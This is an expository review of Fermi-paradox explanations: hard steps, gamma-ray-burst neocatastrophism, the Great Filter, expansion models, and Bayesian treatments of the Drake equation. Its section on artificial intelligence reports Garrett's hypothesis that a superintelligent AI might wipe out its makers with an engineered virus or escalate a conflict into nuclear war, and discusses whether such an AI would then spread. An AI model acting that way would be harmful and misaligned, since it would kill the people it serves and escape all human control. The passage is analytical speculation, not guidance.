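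In another set of runs, life became more fragile as it grew more complex, and the hazard tripled with each of the last steps. The hazard can only rise along the way to intelligence, because a catastrophe that kills all land vertebrates also kills every large-brained animal, but a smaller one might kill only the large-brained animals. In these runs, the steps came closer together towards the present. Animals, land plants, land vertebrates, large brains and language all appeared within about the last 550 million years. Carter's model allows at most one or two hard steps in that time, but a rising hazard could allow more.

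Evolutionary dead ends have the same effect. If life can get stuck in a state that leads nowhere, such as a genetic code that limits complexity, then on planets where intelligence evolves, life must have taken the right step before getting stuck. Catastrophes can clear these dead ends away. Once catastrophes happen much more often than life gets stuck, the steps spread out evenly again, provided the catastrophes do not also undo the steps.

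All these runs combine catastrophes with hard steps, so intelligence is rare in them for both reasons. To test neocatastrophism as a rival to Carter's argument, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall used five easy steps, each taking a tenth of a lifetime on average. Without catastrophes, a planet would then have a 97% chance of producing intelligence in time. The catastrophe rate began at 100 per lifetime and declined exponentially, with tγ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1 lifetime. Each catastrophe undid any progress beyond the second step.

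The results fitted Earth badly. The two safe steps happened early, and the three vulnerable ones happened at very different times on different planets.

### Slow steps in the sea

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's first objection to neocatastrophism is that a declining rate of gamma-ray bursts doesn't explain why life evolved slowly in the deeper sea. Bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, so they should not have delayed evolution in deeper water. Yet complex cells took well over a billion years to appear, and complex animals took about another billion. Carter's model explains these delays with hard steps.

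Ćirković and his colleagues published their main papers between 2003 and 2009, so the papers do not address this test directly, but they suggest some replies. Bursts may also emit cosmic rays, which *Cosmic Irony* describes as able to penetrate kilometres of rock. Ćirković and Vukotić treat bursts only as a placeholder for any large-scale hazard. Global glaciations could have reset life without any outside cause.

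However, a hazard that reached the sea would have to stop doing so early. On Annis's figures, about a dozen bursts have struck since complex cells left their earliest generally accepted traces, roughly 1.8 billion years ago, and those cells have survived continuously. If every burst killed all complex cells, the chance of going that long without one would be about one in 130,000. The usual explanation, survivors' luck, is weak here because galaxy-wide bursts would strike every planet together, leaving no luckier planets in the Galaxy where observers could arise.

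A better reply is that evolution in the sea was slow for reasons unrelated to catastrophes. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's steps are memoryless, so a safe step can be late only if it is slow on average, and such a step will sometimes happen early by luck. But luck can hardly shorten the slow build-up of oxygen. Mills and colleagues and Watson both think that slow changes of this kind delayed complex life. Ćirković and colleagues themselves cite McKay's proposal that plate tectonics delayed complex life on Earth by keeping oxygen low. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall list fixed delays like these among the limitations of hard-step models.

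The objection therefore depends on the steps being memoryless. Using oxygen to explain why Earth was slow avoids the objection, but then catastrophes are no longer needed to explain Earth's delay. Catastrophes are still needed to hold back planets that are billions of years older than Earth and would have had oxygen much sooner.

### Civilisations of many ages

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also object that a falling rate of catastrophes would not make civilisations appear at about the same time. Some lucky planets would complete the vulnerable steps while catastrophes were still frequent, and their civilisations would be hundreds of millions of years older than ours, which is long enough to have settled the Galaxy.

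The number of planets that produce intelligence despite catastrophes depends heavily on the steps being memoryless. If the starting hazard in their test, one catastrophe every 55 million years, never declined, an attempt at the three vulnerable steps would succeed about once in 1,331 tries. But each planet would have dozens of tries, so about 6% would produce intelligence, or some 600 million civilisations among ten billion planets. If the three steps instead always took 1.65 billion years together, the same hazard would leave only about a one-in-twenty chance of even one success among all ten billion planets.

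The objection still holds when durations are fixed, because the hazard declines so slowly, as Annis's own model shows. In it, every planet needs the same amount of time, 200 million years, and every burst hits all of them. He took the transition to begin when the average gap between bursts had grown to about 200 million years, but gaps vary, and a single gap that long is enough to start it. On his figures, the first gap of 200 million years should have begun about 2.7 billion years ago, when the average gap was only 75 million years.

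Intelligence could have evolved on older planets during such gaps. A planet 1.8 billion years older than Earth, with the same history, would have had animals on land 2.2 billion years ago. Annis's rates give an average of three or four long enough gaps between then and 200 million years ago. For the first such gap to occur only now, the current rate would have to be about one Galaxy-wide burst every 80 million years, almost three times Annis's estimate.

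Small differences between planets spread the dates further. If animals on some planets needed only 100 million years, their first long enough gap would have come about five billion years ago. Halving the time needed makes the date more than two billion years earlier because the burst rate changes so slowly. For a "phase transition" to fill the Galaxy within 100 million years, the burst rate would have to drop far more sharply. With tγ at 2.5 billion years, it falls by only 4% in that time, and with Ćirković and colleagues' five billion it falls by 2%.

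The spread of ages is therefore the most serious problem for neocatastrophism. Memoryless steps make it worse, but it remains without them.

### Missing cycles in the fossil record

If catastrophes had been the main obstacle on Earth, the fossil record should show life on land repeatedly starting again. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall imagine a record in which land vertebrates evolve early and go through hundreds of cycles of extinction and recolonisation, or in which brains grow until a catastrophe interrupts the trend. In the actual record, vertebrates reached land only about 340 million years ago. For hundreds of millions of years since then, some animals have been big enough to carry a human-sized brain, but intelligence appeared only recently.

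This objection does not depend on memoryless steps, and a selection effect cannot explain the missing cycles. Survivors must find a calm period just before their own arrival, but selection would not hide earlier cycles from them. For example, a catastrophe 800 million years ago that wiped out some earlier land animals would not have prevented us from evolving later.

Annis's account of brain size could explain why the dinosaurs did not produce intelligence, but then evolution rather than bursts would have caused the delay. Late oxygen could explain why there were no earlier cycles, since large animals could not have lived on land before oxygen built up. In that case, Earth had no large land animals for bursts to wipe out until recently, so its record can neither support nor refute the idea that bursts cleared the land on older planets.

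Combining late oxygen with galaxy-wide bursts is probably the best version of neocatastrophism. It can explain the slow steps in the sea and the missing cycles, but it still needs the bursts to hold back intelligence on every older planet in the Galaxy until almost the same moment, which is what they are least able to do.

### What would test it

Ćirković and Vukotić predict, among other things, that simple life should be common and that astronomers should find no signals from other galaxies, where bursts have declined in much the same way. So far nobody has found such signals, but the hard-step model also predicts their absence, so this does not help us choose between the two explanations.

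They also predict that the risk of extinction has fallen during Earth's history, and they cite a 1984 study by Kitchell and Pena as early support. But if tγ is five billion years, the rate of bursts would have fallen by only about 10% in the past 540 million years, which is too small a change to detect from Earth's five great extinctions.

A more useful prediction is that major extinctions on Earth coincided with bursts of radiation. Such bursts should have left traces on the Moon, where there has been little erosion. If lunar samples contained traces of bursts from the times of several extinctions, the hazard would be far more important than current estimates suggest. This would show that bursts can kill life on Earth, but not that they strike the whole Galaxy at once.

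The ages of other civilisations would be the most direct test of neocatastrophism. If it is right, any civilisations we find should be about as old as ours, and the Galaxy should contain no ruins of much older ones. Under Carter's model, there are probably no others to find. Finding several civilisations of about our age would be strong evidence for neocatastrophism, and finding an artefact a billion years old would refute it.

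## Can destruction after technology keep the galaxy silent?

Natural catastrophes are too rare to offset billions of chances for intelligent life to arise, but a species that develops technology creates new hazards that could strike far more often. Perhaps civilisations keep arising in the Galaxy and nearly all destroy themselves within a few centuries.

If technological civilisations are short-lived, that explains the lack of signals much more easily than the lack of settlers. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) uses optimistic values in the Drake equation that give the Galaxy one new civilisation per century, each lasting 100 to 200 years. Only one or two would then exist at any time, but about 100 million would have arisen over ten billion years. Destruction can explain the lack of settlers only if practically none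 of these civilisations escaped it.

### Hanson's Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that copies itself, such as RNA
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. our present stage
9. an "explosion" of colonisation

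As far as we can tell, nothing around the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed all nine steps, because we would see the results if it had. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, even though biologists, astronomers and social scientists have plausible accounts that make each one look fairly easy.

Hanson expected life to spread because of selection. Crabgrass spreads across a lawn without intending to, because the plants that spread leave the most descendants. Similarly, a few groups that want to settle other stars are enough for a civilisation to spread, even if everyone else prefers to stay at home. A disaster would therefore have to strike early to prevent this. Hanson thought a war would probably have to come before a civilisation had spread across its planetary system, unless the war could destroy the star. Later, if one colony failed, others would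 return and try again.

Finding independent life on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the improbable one probably lies ahead of us. Hanson placed most of the filter in biology. He suggested that nine hard steps averaging about 30 billion years each could account for the filter, if only 1% of stars were suitable and a species like ours had a 1% chance of not destroying itself. Self-destruction then contributes a factor of 100 to a filter of about 10²². Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million escapes war or ecological collapse, but even that would leave most of the filter unexplained.

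### One exception is enough

The main objection to destruction as an explanation for the silence is that only one civilisation would need to launch self-replicating probes, machines that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves there. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) traces this objection to a 1983 paper by David Brin. In 1975, Michael Hart estimated that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years.

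If N civilisations each have a chance p of expanding, the chance that none does is about exp(−Np). If 99.9% of Garrett's 100 million civilisations perish or stay at home, 100,000 still expand. For a better than even chance that none expands, p must be below one in 144 million.

Once a civilisation has several independent settlements, it becomes very hard to destroy. If disaster has a one-in-ten chance of destroying each of ten settlements in a given century, all ten perish in the same century only once in ten billion. Survivors can also replace what they lose. Suppose that disasters destroy each settlement every 1,000 years on average, and that each founds another every 500 years. A lone settlement then has a one-in-three chance of perishing before it founds another. If q is the chance that the settlement and all its descendants eventually die out,

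q = 1/3 + (2/3) × q²

because after a founding both lines have to fail. The solution is q = 1/2. With ten settlements the chance is one in 1,024, and with 30 it is one in a billion.

If disasters destroy settlements faster than survivors can found them, q is 1 and every civilisation eventually dies out, even if it spreads. This requires the hazard to be just as high on every new world.

Settlements can also share risks. If there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once, the civilisation has only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, however many worlds it occupies. Such a disaster is easy to imagine within one planetary system, where warships or infected travellers could reach every planet, but much harder to imagine between the stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so a disaster needs at least 1,000 years to cross a region 1,000 light years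 wide. If something did spread from star to star destroying settlers, we would have to explain why it hasn't arrived here.

Settlers might instead carry the cause of failure with them, such as a hidden defect in the machines they all depend on. The defect could affect distant settlements without spreading between them. To stop expansion, though, it would have to cause failure in every settlement before any of them replaced the design.

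### Filling the universe

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping calculated how few expanding civilisations it would take to fill the universe as well as the Galaxy. His model has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy launches an expansion, the speed u at which expansions spread, and the earliest date one can start. A galaxy changes permanently when it launches an expansion or when a wave from another galaxy reaches it. Kipping calls this "infection" in a purely mathematical sense, which covers anything that spreads by itself and prevents new observers from arising.

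If X is the expected number of expansions that could have reached a given galaxy, the chance that none has is exp(−X), so the filled fraction of the universe is 1 − exp(−X). In a universe that did not expand, a wave launched a time s ago would fill a sphere of radius us. Adding up the launches over a period T gives

X = (π/3) × n × λ × u³ × T⁴

where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. (Each galaxy's own launches add λT, which is negligible unless the waves are very slow.) Kipping's full calculation allows for the expansion of the universe. This helps the waves, because galaxies were closer together when the early ones set out.

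| Speed of expansion | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe by now |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | one per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per million galaxies |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per billion galaxies |

The date of 4.5 billion years is based on the assumption that rocky planets formed almost immediately and that evolution took as long as on Earth. The later date is counted from 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, when the oldest well-dated system of rocky planets formed. Moving ten times as fast fills a thousand times the volume in the same time, so the last threshold is a thousand times lower.

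Half the universe could be full without contradicting anything we see, since we could live in the other half. Kipping replies that half-filling is the tipping point of a rapid transition. The transition is rapid as the launch rate rises, since ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the universe, but it is slow in time. The formula for a universe that does not expand gives another seven billion years to go from half full to 99.9% full, and the accelerating expansion of our own universe makes filling slower. So it would be no great coincidence to live while the universe was half full. What we can infer about the launch rate from an unfilled neighbourhood also depends on how we weigh our own existence as observers.

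The table gives the largest share of civilisations that could expand without filling more than half the universe, if launches began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. The rest would have to fail to expand. The last two rows use Garrett's birth rate and Crawford's assumption of one new civilisation per year.

| Civilisations per galaxy so far | Share that may expand at a tenth of light speed | Share that may expand near light speed |
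|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁹ |

If civilisations are common, destruction can explain the silence only if it is far more reliable than Hanson considered plausible. If only one civilisation has arisen per galaxy, 999,999 in a million must still fail, but civilisations would then be rare even without catastrophes.

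### Expanding civilisations that start late

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues fitted a similar model to observations. Its three parameters are the speed of expansion, a timescale for how often expanding civilisations arise, and a power n. The chance that such a civilisation has arisen in a given place by time t grows as tⁿ. The team estimated n from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, with a middle value of six. They estimated the timescale by treating our own date as typical of the dates at which expanding civilisations begin.

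Hanson and colleagues estimated how fast alien civilisations expand from the fact that we see no alien regions in our sky. If expansion were slower than about a third of light speed, most new civilisations would see such regions, many of them much larger than the full Moon. If it is close to light speed, settlers arrive soon after the first light from their region, leaving little time for anyone to see them coming. They concluded that expanding civilisations travel at more than half light speed, already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and will meet our descendants in about 200 million to two billion years.

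The estimate that 40–50% of the universe is full comes mostly from assuming that our date is typical, so it is not independent evidence. The estimated expansion speed also depends on assuming that settled regions look different from unsettled ones. If the difference is subtle, expansion could be slower, and astronomers might look for large circular borders in the sky.

The model also gives a ratio of quiet civilisations, which never expand, to expanding ones. With n at six, this ratio must exceed 10,000 to one for us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy. If quiet civilisations last a million years, it must exceed ten million to one for us to expect one to be active now. The required ratio grows in proportion to the number of civilisations, so 100 million in the Galaxy's past would take about a trillion quiet civilisations for each expanding one.

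That is 100,000 times less demanding than Kipping's limit near light speed. This is partly because Kipping's launches come at a constant rate from early on, while most expansions in the other model are recent and have not gone far, so that model needs many more of them to fill half the universe. The two papers also count stars differently, and Kipping's figures put about 140 times as many in the same volume. In both models, it is still very unlikely that we are one of many civilisations that fail at an ordinary rate, such as 99%.

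### Could expansion fail without destruction?

Expansion may be slow. The number of launches needed to fill half the universe varies with the inverse cube of the expansion speed, so waves at a hundredth of light speed need about one launch per 1,000 galaxies, and waves at a thousandth need about one per galaxy. Low speeds therefore remove the problem for the wider universe but not for our own Galaxy, which a wave crosses in about 100 million years even at a thousandth of light speed.

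Expansion may also be patchy. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis modelled settlement using percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread through a network with gaps. If each colony has a limited range and only some colonies send out more, settlement can leave large empty regions. It stops altogether if the probability that a colony sends out more falls below a critical value. Later simulations added the movement of stars and settlers who might reject unsuitable worlds. Kipping thinks the suitability of worlds matters less for machines, which need raw materials but not a pleasant climate.

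Perhaps nobody wants to expand. Some readers of Centauri Dreams argued that a one-way probe brings its builders no return. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that only civilisations that give up aggression survive long enough to travel. But if 99.99% of Garrett's civilisations chose not to expand, 10,000 still would. Jason Wright and colleagues used the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations of the silence that require every civilisation to make the same choice. Hanson argued that a civilisation could keep refusing to expand only if it had central control over reproduction, economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

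A physical limit would avoid this difficulty because it would apply to every civilisation. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows whether a machine can survive interstellar travel and keep copying itself without accumulating fatal errors. If it can't, there could be many civilisations and no settlers, whether or not those civilisations survive.

Finally, settlers may be here unnoticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that automated industry lets a civilisation expand using few resources and attracting little notice. A ten-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of light speed carries as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre above Earth's atmosphere in about nine hours. It could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. Ivliev infers from the absence of such probes that no old civilisation within reach developed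 far enough to send them. But as Wright and colleagues noted, hardly anyone has searched the Solar System for alien machines, so our failure to find small, quiet ones is weak evidence for that conclusion.

All of these replies explain the missing settlers without destruction. They help defend the claim that civilisations are common, but they leave little need for catastrophes, because short lives or distance can then account for the missing signals.

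### How dangerous the years before expansion must be

Suppose a civilisation takes W years from gaining the means to destroy itself to founding settlements that could survive without the home planet. If fatal disasters strike at a constant rate h, the fraction of civilisations that survive those W years is exp(−hW). The table shows how often disasters must strike for only one of Garrett's 100 million civilisations in our Galaxy to be expected to survive, and how often they must strike to meet Kipping's limit for expansion at a tenth of light speed.

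| Years before independent settlements | Interval that leaves one exception in the Galaxy | Interval that leaves half the universe empty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 54 years | 31 years |
| 10,000 | 540 years | 310 years |

Our 80 years with nuclear weapons are strong evidence against the shortest intervals in the table. If fatal disasters had struck every six years on average, our chance of lasting this long would have been about one in 400,000. The remaining possibilities are a longer period of moderate danger or a technology we have not yet developed.

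A long period is also a problem, because the civilisation must have advanced technology for thousands of years without settling anywhere else. Hanson thought small, self-reproducing interstellar probes might be possible within a few centuries.

### Nuclear war and engineered disease

Nick Bostrom argues that a technology could act as the Great Filter only if nearly every advanced civilisation discovers it and the discovery nearly always leads to disaster. Because of the one-exception objection, we can add that the disaster must come before the civilisation has independent settlements and leave nothing behind that can expand.

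Nuclear war could come early enough, but it would probably leave survivors. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other modellers expect much less smoke. The review concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave survivors less able to cope with other threats.

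If people survive a war, they can rebuild and try again to expand into space. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's point that even a thousand years of recovery, like Europe's after the fall of Rome, is brief for a civilisation that might last millions. Suppose that only 1% of attempts lead to expansion before a war, and that each recovery takes 10,000 years. A species that lasts 500,000 years gets about 50 attempts, which raises its chance of expanding to 39%. A war with survivors would prevent this only if it left the planet permanently unable to support industry.

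Engineered disease is a better candidate, since it could kill everyone and leave no machines that could spread through the galaxy. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a million people or groups each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending it. The total risk is then one in 1,000 per year, so half of all such civilisations would end within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years.

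The calculation shows how small risks accumulate, but it can explain the silence only if civilisations take a very long time to settle elsewhere. If independent settlements take 1,000 years to found, 37% of civilisations survive until then. To meet Kipping's limit with 100 million civilisations per galaxy, they would have to stay on one planet for about 32,000 years. The risk is also very uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one assessment that extinction from an engineered disease is extremely unlikely and another that puts the chance at one in 30 this century. At one in 30 per century, 71% of civilisations would survive 1,000 years.

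### Population decline

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as a nonviolent filter. Women had 5.3 children each on average in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023. Dougan projects a fall to about 1.35, well below the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. On that projection, about ten million people would remain around 2550 and 10,000 around 3000. Any intelligent species might follow the same path if it has no predators, keeps its infants alive, controls its reproduction and lives well enough to make children a lower priority.

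This decline would happen everywhere only if no group resisted it. A community of one million people that kept growing by 1% a year would have about 150 million members after 500 years, many times more than the rest of humanity on Dougan's projection. Its children would have to keep its habits, and many might not, but over centuries selection favours the groups whose children do. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has reversed its falling birth rate, but that evidence covers whole countries over a few decades and cannot rule out a small exception over 1,000 years.

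The decline is also slow enough that billions of people would still have a century or two to build probes, and their machines could outlast them. Machines don't need consciousness to repair themselves, travel and make copies, yet Dougan expects them to stop once their users are gone because they will never be conscious. Dougan also infers that machines never become conscious from the fact that none have colonised the universe, which assumes that other civilisations existed to build them.

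### Artificial intelligence

Garrett proposes artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, as the filter. He expects it within decades, while a self-sufficient settlement on another planet may take many decades or centuries. If every civilisation develops the two in that order, AI could destroy each one while it still lives on only one planet. He suggests that superintelligent AI might eliminate its makers with an engineered virus, or that military AI might first escalate a conflict into nuclear war. From this argument he derives the lifetime of 100 to 200 years.

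An average lifetime that short is not enough to keep the galaxy silent. If civilisations perished at random after 150 years on average, about one in 800 would last 1,000 years, or some 130,000 of the 100 million. Garrett's account therefore works only if practically no civilisation survives past a certain age. It gives a reason to expect danger on every world, but no reason to expect that danger to destroy every civilisation. Even people who study AI do not usually forecast near-certain disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

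A further problem is that an AI could survive its makers and spread through the Galaxy. Garrett accepts this possibility, and that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel. Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, makes this his central objection in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. An AI that wiped out its makers and then spread would be as conspicuous as they would have been, so their destruction would not explain why nobody has come. For the Galaxy to stay silent, every such AI would have to destroy itself or stay at home.

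Martin Rees and Mario Livio argued in Scientific American in 2024 that AI would not necessarily be expansionist, because natural selection would not shape it. Walton thinks selection would be hard to avoid. Copies spread over many light years could not keep one another identical, and those that copied themselves more would become more numerous. He also finds it strange that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would always stay where it is. An AI that never leaves home can avoid selection between stars, but this explains a silent galaxy only if every such AI stays home.

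AI may be most plausible as the filter if it becomes dangerous before it becomes self-sufficient. It could design a lethal virus, for example, but still need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so it would stop working soon after they died. This is possible, but it doesn't fit Garrett's superintelligence, which he thinks would no longer need its makers. The same thing would also have to happen on practically every world, because one AI that waited until it could look after itself would be enough to start an expansion.

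### Many hazards together

If civilisations are common, no single hazard comes close to the failure rate needed to explain the silence. But the threats in Peacock's long series could also be technological. If civilisations faced 14 independent hazards and each destroyed 90% of those that met it, one in 10¹⁴ would survive them all. That would meet Kipping's limit at a tenth of light speed, even with 100 million civilisations per galaxy.

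But the hazards are independent only if all civilisations are equally vulnerable. Suppose that 1% of them are cautious or united enough to have a 50% chance of surviving each hazard. About one civilisation in 1.6 million would then survive all 14, 60 million times as many as with equal vulnerability. The Galaxy alone would have produced about 60 expanding civilisations, nearly all from that 1%.

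## What the silence can and cannot tell us

The measured hazards look too weak to explain the silence, but the silence might be evidence of unmeasured hazards. That depends on whether silence is more likely in a Galaxy where intelligent life often begins but rarely lasts than in one where it rarely begins.

### One sky, two histories

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis borrow a method that ecologists use for populations with limited room. Suppose that civilisations arise at each empty site at a constant rate λ, that each one faces a constant hazard h, and that a site can hold only one at a time. If F is the share of sites with a civilisation, there are (1 − F)λ births and Fh deaths per site per year. The population changes until the two are equal:

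(1 − F) × λ = F × h

Let r be births over deaths, λ/h. Dividing both sides by h gives (1 − F) × r = F, and therefore

F = r / (1 + r)

Half the sites have a civilisation when r is 1. That share rises to 99.9% when r is 1,000 and falls to about 0.1% when r is 0.001.

Because F depends only on the ratio, very different rates can produce the same observations. The table compares two imaginary galaxies with ten billion sites each.

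| | Busy galaxy | Sparse galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a civilisation at an empty site | 10¹² years | 10¹⁸ years |
| Average lifetime of a civilisation | 100 years | 100 million years |
| Births over deaths, r | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Civilisations alive at any moment | 1 | 1 |
| Civilisations born in 5 billion years | 50 million | 50 |

A search for signals can detect only civilisations whose signals are passing Earth now. A galaxy where few civilisations are born but they last long can have about as many of these as a galaxy where many are born but die young, so a search would have about the same chance of success in either. If it fails, we can't tell whether civilisations are rarely born or die young.

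Settlers, probes and ruins are more informative because they accumulate. In the busy galaxy, we would expect about 50 civilisations, or one in a million, to last 1,400 years by luck. If every civilisation that lasted that long sent out self-copying probes that could reach us, the chance that none had done so would be about one in 5 × 10²¹. The sparse galaxy has a similar problem because each of its civilisations has 100 million years to expand. If more than about one in 70 did, somebody would probably have reached us.

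An even lower birth rate would solve the problem in the sparse galaxy, and that rate has no known lower limit. The busy galaxy has much less room for adjustment, because its civilisations already last only a century on average.

### The fine-tuning objection

Kipping and Lewis direct their main argument at people who expect searches for extraterrestrial intelligence to succeed. They start from a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which a chemist has an unknown compound and a long row of beakers of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly every beaker or in almost none, because it would be a coincidence if the small differences between beakers decided whether it dissolved. By the same reasoning, civilisations should exist on nearly all similar planets or on almost none.

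To put this mathematically, they spread the prior for r evenly over orders of magnitude. Since r = F/(1 − F), the logarithm of r is log F − log(1 − F), and its slope is 1/F + 1/(1 − F). The probability density of F is therefore proportional to

1 / [F × (1 − F)]

This density is very large when F is near 0 or 1 and small in between. Statisticians call it the Haldane prior, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who proposed it in 1932. For F to be between 1% and 99%, r has to be between about 1/99 and 99, a range of four orders of magnitude. If r could be anywhere from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰, the chance that F falls between those values is about 7%.

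Kipping and Lewis rule out F near 1 because nobody has found other civilisations, and because Earth had no technology for nearly all its history. A survey of 10,000 stars can then succeed only if r is well above one in 10,000 but not much above 1. Larger surveys help, but perhaps not enough. If r were 10⁻³⁰, searching all 100 billion stars in the Galaxy instead of 10,000 would raise the chance of success ten-million-fold, but only to 10⁻¹⁹.

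One of the two main ways out is that the population has not yet reached its balance. Reaching it normally takes a few times 1/(λ + h), but a civilisation now spreading through the Galaxy could be pushing the birth rate up. We would then be living during a brief transition, which would be another coincidence.

The other possibility is that F is close to 1 in most of the universe but not here. Expanding civilisations may have filled most of the universe, and we evolved in a gap they haven't reached. Kipping and Lewis also consider a technological ceiling near our present level, or an agreement among all civilisations to hide, but find both contrived. A firm lower limit on r would also help, but they find it hard to imagine getting one without detecting another civilisation.

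Their pessimism doesn't extend to life in general. Nearly every Earth-like planet could have microbes without contradicting anything we see.

The objection makes an empty sky unsurprising but doesn't explain why it is empty, because r could be small either because births are rare or because deaths are frequent. To choose between those explanations, we need separate estimates of how far each rate could plausibly vary.

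### Why single best guesses mislead

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord made such estimates in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They begin with an imaginary Drake equation in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty sky looks like a paradox.

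If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. The average is still 100 civilisations, but much of that comes from a few draws with very large numbers, and the median is only about nine.

People still use narrow ranges for the factors in Drake's equation. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, assumes that the equation's conditional probabilities, including those for the origin of life and of intelligence, lie between 0.1 and 1. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, and 64% were above 100. But when they combined randomly chosen published values for each factor, the number was below one 30% of the time.

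They then chose their own ranges. Most factors vary by one to three orders of magnitude, and the lifetime of a civilisation runs from 100 years to ten billion. The origin of life is far more uncertain, because its rate depends on three things:

- The time available could be anywhere from ten million to ten billion years.
- The volume of suitable chemicals could vary by 20 orders of magnitude or more, since the reactions might need a thin film in a few special places.
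- The rate of success in a given volume is the most uncertain, because the time that a random search takes grows exponentially with the size of the molecule it must find.

Together these give an uncertainty of at least 200 orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord represent it with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Under this distribution, there is a 50% chance that life begins at least once per suitable planet on average, and about a 42% chance that it begins on fewer than one in ten billion.

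With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The table shows the probability that we are alone, before and after taking account of the silence. "Alone" here means that the expected number of civilisations is below one.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars searched | 53% | 39% |
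| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence barely changes the probabilities, and nearly all of the change comes from the apparent absence of settlers. That absence is less certain than it looks, because small machines might be here unnoticed. If there were a one-in-ten chance that we would have missed settlers even if they were here, the 99.6% would fall to about 91%.

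The results don't depend much on the other factors. Even when the researchers set all of them to the most optimistic published values, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was 41% before accounting for the silence. They also cite a simpler argument by Max Tegmark, who gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of the distance between neighbouring civilisations. The observable universe is only six orders of magnitude wider than the Galaxy, and the distance has no upper limit. If our nearest neighbour isn't in the Galaxy, it is therefore probably outside the observable universe.

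### Which factor the silence changes most

The silence lowers the median estimate of the share of suitable planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, but it lowers the median estimate of how long civilisations last by at most about half. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that the improbable step is probably behind us, and that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

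As a simplified example, suppose the chance of a site producing a civilisation could be anywhere from 1 down to 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the chance of that civilisation surviving and expanding anywhere from 1 down to 10⁻⁸, with equal weight on each order of magnitude. The silence implies that the product of the two chances is below 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one success per ten billion sites. Nearly every possible value of the first chance is low enough to ensure this by itself, so we learn almost nothing about survival. The median chance of surviving and expanding falls only from one in 10,000 to one in 11,000.

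If the chance of producing a civilisation could be no lower than 10⁻⁷, that chance alone could no longer explain the silence, and the median chance of surviving and expanding would drop to about one in 3.4 million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord find a similar threshold in their model. Their conclusion would change if the uncertainty about the steps that led to us fell below seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance that a civilisation becomes detectable were also radically uncertain.

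Their model points to the origin of life as the reason intelligent life looks rare, partly because it allows little uncertainty about later evolution. In the model, the chance that life leads to intelligence varies by only three orders of magnitude, but several hard steps could make it far lower. Including hard steps would shift part of the explanation from the origin of life to later evolution, though the explanation would still lie in our past.

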